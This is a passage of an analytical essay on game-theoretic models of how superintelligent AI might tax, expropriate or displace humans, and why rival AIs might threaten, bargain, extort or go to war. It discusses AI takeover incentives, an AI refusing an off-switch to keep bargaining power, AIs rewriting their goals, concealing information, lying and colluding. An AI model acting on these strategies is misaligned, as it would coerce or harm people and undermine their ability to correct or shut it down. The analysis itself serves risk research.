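People now move first. If they produce a lot of zinc, the superintelligence will steal it all. They therefore produce only enough for themselves, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the superintelligence wants more, it has to pay them in advance to make it. They then make the zinc and hand it over. If they break their promise to deliver, it takes what little they have.

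The superintelligence will pay in advance only if the zinc, after allowing for the delay, is worth more to it than its next best project. Suppose the zinc would bring it a benefit of 20 and the other project would bring 15. It will pay if its patience over the delay is at least 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. If the other project would bring 19, the required patience rises to 0.95. If the superintelligence isn't patient enough, it ignores the humans, who stay poor but keep what they have.

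Thompson's own payoffs don't support his presentation of this case as the bleakest. If the superintelligence is patient enough to pay, people do as well as they did when they could punish theft, and better than under the monopolist, which taxes them forever. They do better than under the monopolist because Thompson lets people stop producing in this case but not in that one. If they could stop in both, they might negotiate a lower tax with the monopolist.

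A more serious problem is that, in the model, the superintelligence can trade with people, steal from them or ignore them, but can't threaten them. Thompson is right that nobody can steal zinc that doesn't exist, but a strong enough mind could order people to make it and hurt those who refused. We would worry about exactly this sort of coercion from such a mind. The advance payment also has to be something the superintelligence can't steal back, such as food that people eat straight away.

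### When the taker can do the work itself

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the superintelligence, they cannot leave, and the superintelligence is impatient. However, the second and third versions of his model also assume that *T* is greater than *s*, meaning that the superintelligence gets more each year by taxing people than it could after taking everything. This assumption is reasonable if zinc production depends on human workers who would be demoralized by losing everything, but much less reasonable if the superintelligence can run the mines itself.

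Suppose it can, and would get 50 a year from the seized mines instead of 10. The condition becomes 50*d* ≥ 60, so *d* would have to be at least 1.2. Since *d* can't be more than 1, no amount of patience is enough. The following table compares the two cases.

| Patience (*d*) | Value of taxing 40 a year | Value of taking everything, then 10 a year | Value of taking everything, then 50 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
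| 0.5 | 80 | 110 | 150 |
| 0.67 | 120 | 120 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 190 | 550 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 1,090 | 5,050 |

In the last column, patience strengthens the incentive to take everything. Taking everything beats taxing by 70 for the least patient mind in the table and by 1,050 for the most patient, because a more patient mind gives more weight to the later years, when it will get 50 a year instead of 40.

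Leaving doesn't help people here either, because they would leave the mines behind. Sanctions could still help, since punishment hurts an offender even if the offender doesn't need its victims. But they would have to be severe. At a patience of 0.9, a takeover would be a bad idea only if the superintelligence lost more than 150 units as a result, and at 0.99, more than 1,050.

The value of *s* is also likely to rise over time as a superintelligence's machines improve. A young superintelligence with few robots may get only 10 a year from empty mines, so it taxes people. When *s* reaches 30, the required patience is already 0.86, and at 40 no amount of patience is enough, even if the superintelligence has become no greedier.

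### What comparative advantage leaves out

Thompson defends the assumption that *T* exceeds *s* by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a superintelligence could refine 100 kilograms of zinc or design 1,000 components, while a person could refine one kilogram or design one component. The superintelligence gives up ten designs for each kilogram of zinc it refines, while the person gives up only one. If the person sells zinc to the superintelligence for five designs per kilogram, both are better off than they would be working alone. Thompson concludes that a superintelligence would leave the zinc to humans and save its processors for tasks such as interstellar engineering.

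The principle is sound, but it shows only that trading with people is better than ignoring them, not that it is better than taking what they own. People need land, energy and materials to live, and those may be worth more to the superintelligence than anything people make with them. If the resources that keep one person alive could instead run a machine that refines three kilograms of zinc an hour, the superintelligence loses two kilograms every hour it leaves that person in place, even if it gets the whole kilogram they refine. Horses could still do useful farm work after tractors arrived, but most farmers stopped keeping them because the work was no longer worth the feed.

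The superintelligence can also build a simple machine to mine the zinc, so it doesn't have to choose between mining and engineering, as Thompson suggests it must. Getting the zinc then takes whatever resources the machine needs, rather than an hour the superintelligence could have spent on engineering.

The comparison is especially bad for weaker minds that run on computers. An uploaded person needs no farmland, so their upkeep might be tiny, but the hardware that runs them could run a copy of the stronger mind instead, and that copy would probably get more done. Unless the uploaded person can do something the copy can't, their work will never be worth as much as the hardware they occupy.

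Enslaving people isn't worthwhile if their upkeep exceeds their output. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, hunter-gatherer bands had little incentive to enslave each other because people produced too little to make subjugating them worthwhile. But one band might still gain by driving another off good hunting ground, and a superintelligence might likewise gain by driving off people who lived on top of something it wanted.

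Comparative advantage protects the weak when the stronger mind wants something that only they can produce. A superintelligence that wanted honest opinions from independent minds, or wanted to see how human music would develop on its own, would destroy what it valued if it seized control of the people involved. This could protect people very well, but only if the superintelligence had an unusual interest in them.

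Thompson also thinks a superintelligence that needs nothing from humans would have little reason to steal, though its projects might do great damage as a side effect. He suggests that people could then pay it to stop, and would have more reason to find a way to pay as the damage got worse. But people could have a strong reason to pay and still lack the means, just as frogs do when people drain their marsh. A superintelligence that needs nothing from us is also hard to bribe, and one that wants something we have may prefer to take it.

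### Why it might not leave a region alone

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), offers a more general model of the same choice. An agent acts in a universe made up of separate regions and wants to bring them into the states it values most. It needs resources to act, and it can get additional resources from some regions. It may be indifferent to a region, meaning that what happens there matters to it only through the resources it can get.

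"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" proves that under certain conditions, every best plan for an agent includes getting resources from a region it is indifferent to. The agent must be able to get those resources in a way that returns whatever it puts in, as a solar panel eventually returns the energy spent on making it. The resources must also let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them. A further theorem covers an agent that cares about the region. If the most it could gain or lose from what happens there is 10 units of utility, and the resources would let it gain more than 10 extra units elsewhere, it will still take them.

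The theorems apply however the agent gets resources, including by buying them, so an agent in the model trades for as long as trade brings in more than force or any other method. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this point in reply to earlier writers who expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically because of the gains from cooperation. They think this expectation is reasonable only while a machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

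The agent has unlimited patience because it judges a plan only by the final state of the universe. The paper therefore confirms, in a different model, that patience alone doesn't protect anyone.

They illustrate the theorems with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, permanently ruining it, or use a unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to a region, and there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to work on, it burns every bit there or all but one. If it cares about the region, it turns bits into 1s and burns the rest. Either way, people who lived there and liked the original pattern would lose it. An agent that cares about our region is therefore not necessarily safer for us than one that doesn't, because it may value something quite different there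 from what we do.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a superintelligence could take energy from the Earth as well as from space. Some people think it would find so much energy in space that it would leave the Earth alone, but they would have to show that stripping the Earth uses more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares note that each square metre of land receives roughly 10^7 joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on an average square metre hold about ten times as much energy.

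A person eats about 10^7 joules of food a day, and the world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that land and turning a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would supply about 4 × 10^9 joules a day, or 400 times the energy in the person's food. Today people are well worth the land that feeds them, because they do many things that no machine can do with that much electricity. It is much less clear whether they would still be worth it to a superintelligence with mature technology, though it could also feed them using far less land.

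The model has important limits, most of them noted in the original paper. The agent always finds the best plan, which no real mind could do. The agent also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its death or self-improvement only crudely. The model deals poorly with other agents of similar power because they appear only as part of what the agent predicts. It is therefore a better description of a superintelligence without equals than of one that must worry about what its neighbours will do.

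*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also points out that most actions that make some things possible rule out others. A superintelligence that burned the Earth's forests for energy would lose the chance to study them, and it might later want that chance more than the energy. We therefore can't assume that taking more always leaves a mind better able to get what it wants, especially if it expects to learn more about its own goals.

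### Fear of its own servants

A superintelligence might also avoid becoming powerful. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans (2018), starts from a "jungle" economy in which anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. An AI that wants paperclips begins with no strength. It can turn resources into strength, first robbing the weakest people and then using what it takes to become strong enough to rob the next weakest. If gaining strength takes few enough resources compared with what there is to steal, the AI ends up with everything.

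Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires one that specialises in gaining power. This specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take all of its resources to gather still more power, leaving it with no paperclips. The paperclip AI can foresee this, so it never switches the specialist on. It faces the same problem with its creation that humans face with theirs. It will still create AIs that do research, because they have no power to rob it. Otherwise it gets its resources by voluntary trade.

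The obvious solution is to build a specialist that wants only to hand over what it seizes. Gans replies that the specialist could never be certain that it had enough power or that it wouldn't be needed again, so it would keep gathering power and use up resources the paperclip AI wanted.

Human rulers have this problem too, and many have kept their armies weak or divided because they feared their own generals. But nearly all have kept an army, usually because their neighbours had one. Gans's paperclip AI has no comparable rival. If several AIs lived near each other, one that refused to build up its strength for fear of its servants could lose everything to a neighbour that took the risk.

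The argument also depends heavily on the first assumption. Gans acknowledges that it fails for an AI that can improve itself directly while keeping its original goal, because such an AI never has to trust anyone else. He says he can't settle whether such self-improvement is possible. Thompson considers the harder case of a superintelligence strong enough to control any agents it creates. A superintelligence that could reliably copy its own goals into its servants would have little to fear from them. Much of the progress people hope to make in AI safety would also make it easier for an AI to do this.

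### What restraint means for the victims

Thompson acknowledges that his restrained superintelligence is still a thief. People get nothing in return for the tax. By the definition used here, the superintelligence preys on every one of them every year, so predation would be extremely common in this future even if it killed no one.

The tax could also be very heavy. Suppose people would produce 100 units if untaxed, and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. A tax of 100% would bring in nothing, because nobody would work. The superintelligence collects the most at 50%, when people produce 50 units and it takes 25. They keep the other 25, a quarter of what they would have had without the tax. Although the tax halves production, the superintelligence has no reason to lower it, because a lower tax would bring in less.

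It takes only half because people respond to heavier taxes by working less. A superintelligence may be able to prevent that. If it can watch every worker all the time, or alter their brains so that they work hard without reward, it can take nearly everything without reducing output. Human rulers have had to leave their subjects something partly because they lacked these abilities.

Thompson argues that the same logic would protect slaves. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these let it extract more value over the long run, and would avoid torture that reduced output. But torture doesn't always reduce output. American slave owners had a long-term stake in the people they owned, and many whipped slaves to make them pick cotton faster. An owner also has no self-interested reason to feed someone too old or ill to be useful again, unless neglecting that person would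 make the others work less.

A stake in a group's output does not give a ruler a reason to keep any particular member alive. A poultry farmer has an encompassing interest in his flock, so he keeps off foxes, pays for vaccines and makes sure there will be chickens next year, but he still kills every bird. A superintelligence with the same interest in humanity might preserve our species for a very long time while treating each of us as replaceable.

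Some restraint by the ruler would still benefit its subjects. People who keep a quarter of what they could produce may have lives worth living, and a population that survives might later escape, become harder to rob, or persuade its ruler to be kinder. Thompson suggests that a ruler might bind itself to a fixed tax to encourage its subjects to invest more, although they would need some reason to believe it would keep its word. But their safety would depend on how much they produced compared with whatever could replace them. If their work stopped being worth their keep, they could rely only on their ruler's kindness, as Hume's powerless creatures had to.

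## Why equally powerful rational agents may still threaten and fight

Two superintelligences of about equal strength have a reason to leave each other alone even if neither is kind, because each can inflict heavy losses on an attacker. They may still fight, as human states in the same position often have.

### The bargain that should exist

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that war between rational sides is puzzling because fighting destroys things that both value. Whatever division a war would lead to, both sides would do better to agree on it beforehand without fighting. Each side might gain more from a war than it would lose, and there may be no authority to stop them, but neither fact explains why they can't find a deal that both like better.

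Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as the output of a star. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 0.1 in the war whoever wins. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.3, so both do better than fighting if A gets between 0.5 and 0.7. The width of this range, 0.2, equals their combined losses from war, so a more destructive war would leave more room for a deal.

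The result holds only if neither side is too fond of gambling. Suppose A values a share by its square, so that half the prize is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. A would then need a share of about 0.71 to match what it expects from war, but B won't concede more than 0.7. A being whose main project is nearly worthless until finished might have preferences like this.

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies Fearon's approach to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with at least broadly human abilities. The post is part of the series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022). Leaving aside some implausible cases, Clifton thinks rational agents fail to reach a bargain because they hide information, can't bind themselves to keep a promise, can't divide the prize or draw lots for it,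 or have made incompatible commitments.

### What each side hides

Suppose A doesn't know how much B would suffer in a war. If B's losses would be 0.1, B will concede up to 0.7. If they would be 0.3, B will concede up to 0.9. A can demand 0.7 and be sure of getting it, or demand 0.9 and risk a war worth only 0.5 to A. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B's losses would be high, the larger demand is worth 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, so A makes it. A has reasoned correctly, but there is still a 40% chance of war, even though a settlement would have left both sides better off.

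B can't remove the danger by announcing that it will fight, because it would say the same if it were bluffing. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warnings had little effect, because German leaders knew that Russia had a reason to exaggerate. One of them had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A convincing signal must be one that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising an army, but such signals can bring war closer.

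Revealing an advantage can also destroy it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan might have got better terms by explaining how it planned to win, but the plan would then have been less likely to work.

Greater intelligence should remove some of these disagreements. In theory, two perfect reasoners with the same evidence reach the same estimate, so if two parties still disagree after sharing everything they know, at least one has reasoned badly. Fearon suspects that such failures matter a great deal among humans. He knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took an opponent's stubbornness as evidence that their own chances of winning were lower than they had thought.

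Even a better reasoner can't see a weapon that its rival has hidden. Clifton suggests that AGIs could make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the bargain requires. One AGI could then prove its odds of winning without revealing the weapon that gives it those odds. This assumes that minds can inspect each other reliably. Clifton also warns that a civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that its rival could discover it only by running simulations that take a lot of computing power.

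Some beings will prefer to stay opaque. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids only the fields if it can't tell which it is. An AI known to be incapable of lying will announce a strong castle, so the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If the AI loses 10 when the castle is destroyed and 3 when the fields are raided, the honest AI loses 5 on average, while a known liar always loses 3.

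### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides can know everything about each other and still fight. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim of a betrayal may not survive to punish it.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 75% if it strikes first and 45% if B does. If fighting also loses each side 10% of the value of what they are dividing, A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 65%, and B only if A gets at most 55%, so no split satisfies both. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first has often been this large between states, since the European powers had the same weapons in the years before 1914 and stayed at peace. A smaller advantage still narrows the range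 of splits that both sides would accept.

A shift in power can have the same effect even when striking first brings no advantage. Suppose the prize yields 1 unit of value now and 1 later, and the winner of a war keeps everything it yields from then on. A is growing stronger, and would have a 30% chance of winning a war now and an 80% chance later. Each side would lose 0.1 units by fighting at either time.

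- Later, war would be worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to B, so A will be able to demand 0.9 and leave B with 0.1.
- Now, the most that A can offer B is the whole of the first payment. The best B can hope for from peace is therefore 1 + 0.1 = 1.1.
- If B attacks now, it has a 70% chance of winning both payments, which is worth 1.4 − 0.1 = 1.3.

B therefore attacks. Both would have preferred a deal that gave B 0.7 each time, since B would get 1.4 instead of 1.3, and A would get 0.6 instead of 0.5. But A would have an incentive to break that deal once it was strong. B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would then have to accept, even if it doesn't expect A to attack it later.

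Patience can make this worse. Fearon also analyses a version in which the payments never end. Let *d* be B's patience, measured as before, *c* its cost of war, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ A's chance of winning before and after the shift. B attacks when

*dp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *d*)².

If *d* is 0.99 and a war costs B as much as five full payments, B will attack to stop A's chance of winning from rising from 50% to 51%. Such a small shift is enough because, in this model, A will give B only the least it will accept in every later period. If war instead costs both sides the same and they will share the savings from peace equally, B attacks only if A's chance would otherwise rise to about 56% or more. A reliable custom of fair division could therefore prevent some wars.

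Superintelligences might have better solutions. A rising power can limit its own growth or hand over some of its new strength, as European states sometimes did when they let rivals make compensating gains. More thoroughly, Clifton describes two sides building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. This would solve the problem if both could verify the successor and neither could keep a hidden army. But greater intelligence may also speed up shifts in power, leaving less time to arrange any of this.

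A lottery would also work for a prize that nobody can divide, such as a holy site. If it gave A a 60% chance, it would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is better than war for both. It would even satisfy the A that values shares by their square. Fearon mentions reports that Mafia bosses drew lots for construction contracts, so the method doesn't require superhuman intelligence. But the loser has no reason to accept the result if it can still fight, so Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Fearon also doubts that many prizes are indivisible, since the parties can usually compensate each other with something else.

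### War between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses the bargaining model to argue that there is a significant chance of war between AI and humanity. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with human goals, can reason strategically, and are collectively about as powerful as humans. He leaves out much stronger systems because they would lose almost nothing by fighting.

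He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win. They would have no previous wars to learn from, and nobody knows how to convert a score on an AI test into a chance of victory. Some people may also be so sure machines will remain docile that they put humanity's chance of winning at 100% and see nothing to negotiate.

He also expects power to shift, because AI systems improve quickly and sometimes in jumps. The most obvious compromises would also shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would humans who let an AI improve itself. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some small islands. The Finns refused partly because they thought Stalin would use the islands to press for more.

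Goldstein's most original point is that a war between humans and AIs might escalate because limits would be hard to establish. Human enemies often limit a war without negotiating, by stopping at boundaries that both recognise, such as a coastline or a ban on poison gas. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. In Goldstein's simple game, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Restraint is the better choice only if each side thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show it too. Each side may find it hard to be that confident if the AIs have no civilians or cities for humans to spare in return, and if their data centres are in the middle of human cities.

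He proposes better measurement of AI abilities, limits on how fast they grow, trade between AIs and humans, and perhaps a physical territory for AIs, for which he suggests Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of a published price list, which would match each human city with a computing cluster that would be destroyed if the city were.

These arguments are reasons to think war is more likely than between two human states, but they don't establish how likely. Some differences between AIs and humans could also make war less likely. An AI trained on an enormous amount of human writing may understand human limits and red lines better than many human enemies have. Making AIs more like humans, as Goldstein suggests, could give them our sense of where to stop, but also our desire for revenge.

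### Agents that alter their own goals

People can sign contracts or stake their reputations to get others to trust their promises, but a machine might be able to earn that trust by changing what it wants. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI that promises to reward Alice if she treats it well. Once she has, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her. Alice foresees this, so she treats it badly. The AI would do better to give itself a strong aversion to breaking its word and let Alice see that it has.

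Changing its goals serves an AI's original goals only if others treat it better as a result, so they must be able to observe its goals at least partly. An AI with no rivals would have no reason to change, but one with a few powerful neighbours might adopt some of their goals in exchange for their trust. This is an important exception to the idea that a clever agent will always protect its final goals, though the agent still makes the change to serve those goals.

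Agreeing to change goals can also go badly wrong. In one example, an AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants thumbtacks become allies, and each comes to care equally about both. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its tastes. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks make this a good deal by their new goals. After two voluntary changes, the first AI hates paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted.

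The AI could have protected itself by refusing any later change that its original goals would condemn, but its ally would then have had less reason to trust it. The ally also has to worry that the AI has hidden a program that will later restore its old goals. The ability to rewrite goals also makes reputation less reliable, since a known cheat can change its goals and claim to be honest.

Competition could push the process much further. Suppose many AIs have barely enough resources to survive, and the ones that care most about pleasing allies and punishing enemies get slightly more. To survive, each AI then has to care a little more about these things than its rivals do, until little remains of its original goals. Miller and colleagues note that the AIs might agree to limit this race, but each would be tempted to cheat. They offer illustrations rather than a full model, and the extreme outcome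 requires that all the AIs have the same technology and that none has resources to spare.

### Why extortion can pay

A being that can make its promises credible can usually make its threats credible too. Suppose an extortionist can destroy something worth 50 to its victim and demands 30 to leave it alone. If the victim refuses, the extortionist would lose 5 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so a sensible victim ignores it. But if the extortionist has visibly altered itself so that it will carry out the threat regardless, the victim does better to hand over 30 than to lose 50, and the extortionist gains 30 without having to destroy anything.

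The victim can respond in kind by making itself unable to give in. An extortionist that knows this expects to lose 5 and gain nothing, so it doesn't make the threat. This works only against extortionists that foresee the refusal. Others may misjudge the victim, disbelieve its claims, or have bound themselves to carry out their threats before they knew anything about the victim.

Suppose 100 extortionists can threaten a victim, who would lose 3,000 by paying them all. If the victim refuses them all and 90 foresee this and stay away, the other ten destroy things worth 500 in total, so refusing is better. If only 30 foresee it, the other 70 do damage worth 3,500. Refusing is better as long as more than 40 foresee it, and the number needed may be lower because paying would attract more extortionists.

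The threshold depends heavily on how much harm is at stake. If each extortionist could do 3,000 in damage but still demanded only 30, a policy of refusal would be worse than paying if more than one in 100 extortionists failed to foresee it. A mind that cares about trillions of others is particularly vulnerable to extortion, because an enemy can threaten so much of what it values.

A refusal policy also needs a definition of a threat. Miller and colleagues point out that a barista who won't hand over a coffee without payment is withholding something until he gets what he wants. An AI that refused all such demands couldn't buy a coffee. To separate trade from extortion, it needs a baseline of what each side is entitled to, and two beings may choose different baselines.

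### Races to commit

An agent that gains by binding itself before others do has a reason to hurry. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to throw away the steering wheel wins. In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and, unless they have their reputation to consider, give in to any credible threat.

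An agent gives way to commitments it already knows about, so the order in which agents learn about each other matters, not clock time. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows little, even though everyone would do better if they all thought for longer. In a game of chicken, two drivers crash if each throws away the steering wheel before seeing what the other has done.

Suppose two agents are negotiating over $100. Each can either stay flexible or bind itself to take no less than $80. Two flexible agents get $50 each. A flexible agent that meets a committed one accepts $20, and two committed agents get nothing. If the other agent commits with probability *r*, committing yields an average of 80(1 − *r*) and staying flexible yields 50(1 − *r*) + 20*r*. These are equal when *r* is 0.6, so if both agents commit 60% of the time, neither can gain by changing its policy. But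 36% of negotiations then end with nothing, and each agent gets $32 on average instead of the $50 each would get if both stayed flexible.

Agents that only want fairness can also get into this position. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each decide, early on, to punish bullies severely, but judge fairness by different standards from bargaining theory. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. Suppose A and B are dividing a supply of energy, and B has no use for more than half of it. The Nash solution gives each of them half. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds, because each then gets two thirds of its maximum possible gain. If A follows the second standard and asks for two thirds, B, which follows the first, will consider it a bully. If both have bound themselves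 to punish bullying, they will fight a war that neither wanted.

Kokotajlo argues that even if threats and costly fights are fairly rare among humans today, they may not be among machines. A machine could alter its code to bind itself much more firmly than a person can, and some machines would have less to fear from retaliation. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one, and an agent clever enough to follow the argument may also be clever enough to wait before binding itself.

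Clashing commitments are the cause of conflict that greater intelligence does least to remove. Clifton notes that even perfect honesty and perfectly binding promises don't solve the problem, since agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Better ways of making commitments could even increase the danger by encouraging more threats. Agents could soften their commitments by adding that both sides will try bargaining again under different rules if the commitments clash. This helps only if both sides think of it in time, and they could still clash in the next round.

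Whether superintelligences could easily solve commitment races remains unsettled. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that a superintelligence could avoid being influenced by another just by not simulating it before committing. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still hoped the method would stop a small clash between commitments from turning into a disaster.

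### Making failed threats harmless

A surrogate goal is meant to reduce the damage done when a threat fails and is carried out. In Clifton's example, an AI treats a threat to simulate clouds exactly as it treats a threat against the things its overseers actually value. An extortionist that only wants payment can make either threat, and the AI will give in just as often. If the AI refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat to simulate clouds, nothing the overseers value is harmed.

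Miller and colleagues describe a similar trick. A machine that wants paperclips makes itself hate green ones, so that future enemies will try to hurt it by making green paperclips, which would still serve its original goal. But the machine now really does hate green paperclips, so it will spend resources on preventing or destroying them, which is wasteful in terms of its original goal.

A surrogate goal works only if the extortionist is at least as willing to target the surrogate as the real goal. If simulating clouds takes more resources than doing real harm, the extortionist will threaten the real harm. If it takes far fewer, more extortionists may find threats worthwhile. The extortionist must also believe that the AI minds the clouds as much as it claims to. Spiteful enemies will want to do the real damage anyway. Even when the surrogate works, it reduces destruction without stopping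 extortion, because the AI still loses whatever it concedes.

Safe Pareto improvements are a broader class of such arrangements. The parties change how they will deal with each other so that nobody ends up worse off, however the original conflict would have gone. In the original example, A and B could agree to draw lots whenever they would have gone to war, with a 60% chance for A. The lottery saves each of them 0.1 every time, and they don't have to agree in advance on a fair split.

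This is safe only if both sides keep bargaining as if failure still meant war. Once failure does little harm, an A that would have accepted a share of 0.55 has a reason to hold out for at least 0.6, which leaves B worse off. Clifton adds that the published version of the idea relies on a strong ability to disclose information and make commitments, so the early, opaque systems that may need it most would be the least able to use it.

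*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2026) sets out research on how agents could lose the chance to use such arrangements and a plan to test whether current AI systems bargain in ways that are incompatible with them. It predicts clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and notes uncertainty about how much those results would reveal about future systems. It also acknowledges that the work could backfire.

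### Would superintelligences always settle?

Some people expect superintelligences to solve all these problems. They argue that both sides would foresee the waste of war, so failing to avoid it would show that they weren't very intelligent. The two sides could simulate the war and accept the result, or merge into a single mind that pursued both sets of goals, weighted by how strong each side had been. If one side had a secret weapon, the other could promise it a larger share for proving that the weapon existed.

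This is a good argument that they would try very hard to settle. But to simulate the war accurately, each side would have to reveal its secrets, and before merging, each would have to check that the other had handed over everything it had. They would also have to choose one settlement from the many that both would prefer to war. In the original example, A wants 0.7 and B wants A to have 0.5, so each has a reason to hold out, and intelligence helps both do so.

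The argument also assumes that each superintelligence is a single agent that suffers all the losses from its decisions. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders take the gains while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. A civilisation of a trillion minds could have the same problem if the minds that chose war expected others to die in it.

War between superintelligences could still be rare. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Most human disputes end without violence, and superintelligences would have more ways to settle theirs. The danger seems greatest early on, when power is shifting quickly and minds may be able to start a war before they can prove their intentions. Commitments made then could cause wars much later.

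A settlement can also be predatory. Suppose A holds 0.4 of the prize and has a 60% chance of winning a war. If B knows this, A can threaten to attack and demand a total share of 0.7, and B will give up 0.3 without a fight. In the model this is a complete success because nothing is destroyed, but by the definition used here, A has preyed on B by coercion.

Third parties may do even worse. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists collusion alongside conflict and miscoordination as one of the main ways groups of AI agents can go wrong, because agents that cooperate well can do so at someone else's expense. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria eased the tensions between them by dividing almost a third of Poland's territory among themselves, a bargain all three preferred to war.

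## Deception and secret wrongdoing between minds that can inspect each other

The three powers that divided Poland had to rely on one another to stop at the agreed borders. Nearly every bargain gives someone a chance to cheat, and cheating is most tempting when nobody else would ever discover it.

### The ring and the Foole

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon challenges Socrates with the story of the ring of Gyges. A shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible, and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon then imagines giving such a ring to a just man and to an unjust man. He claims both would take whatever they liked, which would show that people are just only because they fear the consequences of being unjust.

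Thomas Hobbes raised the same doubt about promises in *Leviathan* (1651). A character he calls the Foole admits that people make agreements and that breaking them is unjust, but asks whether it might still be reasonable for someone to break one when doing so benefits him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hume's example of the difficulty. One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. If the neighbour helps today, the first farmer will have no selfish reason to return the help tomorrow. The neighbour foresees this, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

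Hobbes relied mainly on a sovereign to punish cheats, but he also answered the Foole directly. Nobody survives for long without allies, and allies will keep a man like the Foole only if they misjudge him, so he can't sensibly stake his life on their mistake. This is good advice for ordinary people, but someone with the shepherd's ring could safely rely on others to misjudge him.

### Gauthier's condition

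In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without appealing to kindness or punishment. He asked what kind of agent it is in one's interest to be. Mintoff's *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (1993) explains the two kinds Gauthier compared. A straightforward maximiser, or exploiter, keeps an agreement only when no alternative would benefit it more. A constrained maximiser, or cooperator, keeps a fair agreement even when it could gain by cheating, if it expects to do better than it would if nobody cooperated. If it thinks the others will cheat, it cheats too.

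Cooperators benefit because others let them into agreements that exclude known exploiters. Parfit (2001) objects that an exploiter who appeared trustworthy would do even better. Gauthier replies that people are too translucent for this, meaning that others can't see their intentions clearly but sometimes detect a pretence. As Koons (1994) summarises the argument, an agent is more likely to pass for a cooperator if it is one.

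Everything then depends on how much more likely. In Gauthier's example, two agents meet once and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. An agent gets 1 if it exploits the other, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if both defect and 0 if the other exploits it. Three quantities describe the population:

- *r* is the share of its members who are cooperators.
- *p* is the probability that two cooperators who meet will recognise each other and so cooperate.
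- *q* is the probability that a cooperator who meets an exploiter will fail to recognise it while the exploiter recognises the cooperator, so that exploitation follows.

In all other meetings both sides defect and get 1/3. A cooperator gains an extra 1/3 when it meets and recognises another cooperator, and loses 1/3 when an exploiter fools it, so on average it gets

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

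An exploiter gains an extra 2/3 whenever it fools a cooperator, so it gets

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

The cooperator does better when

*p* ÷ *q* > 1 + 1 ÷ *r*.

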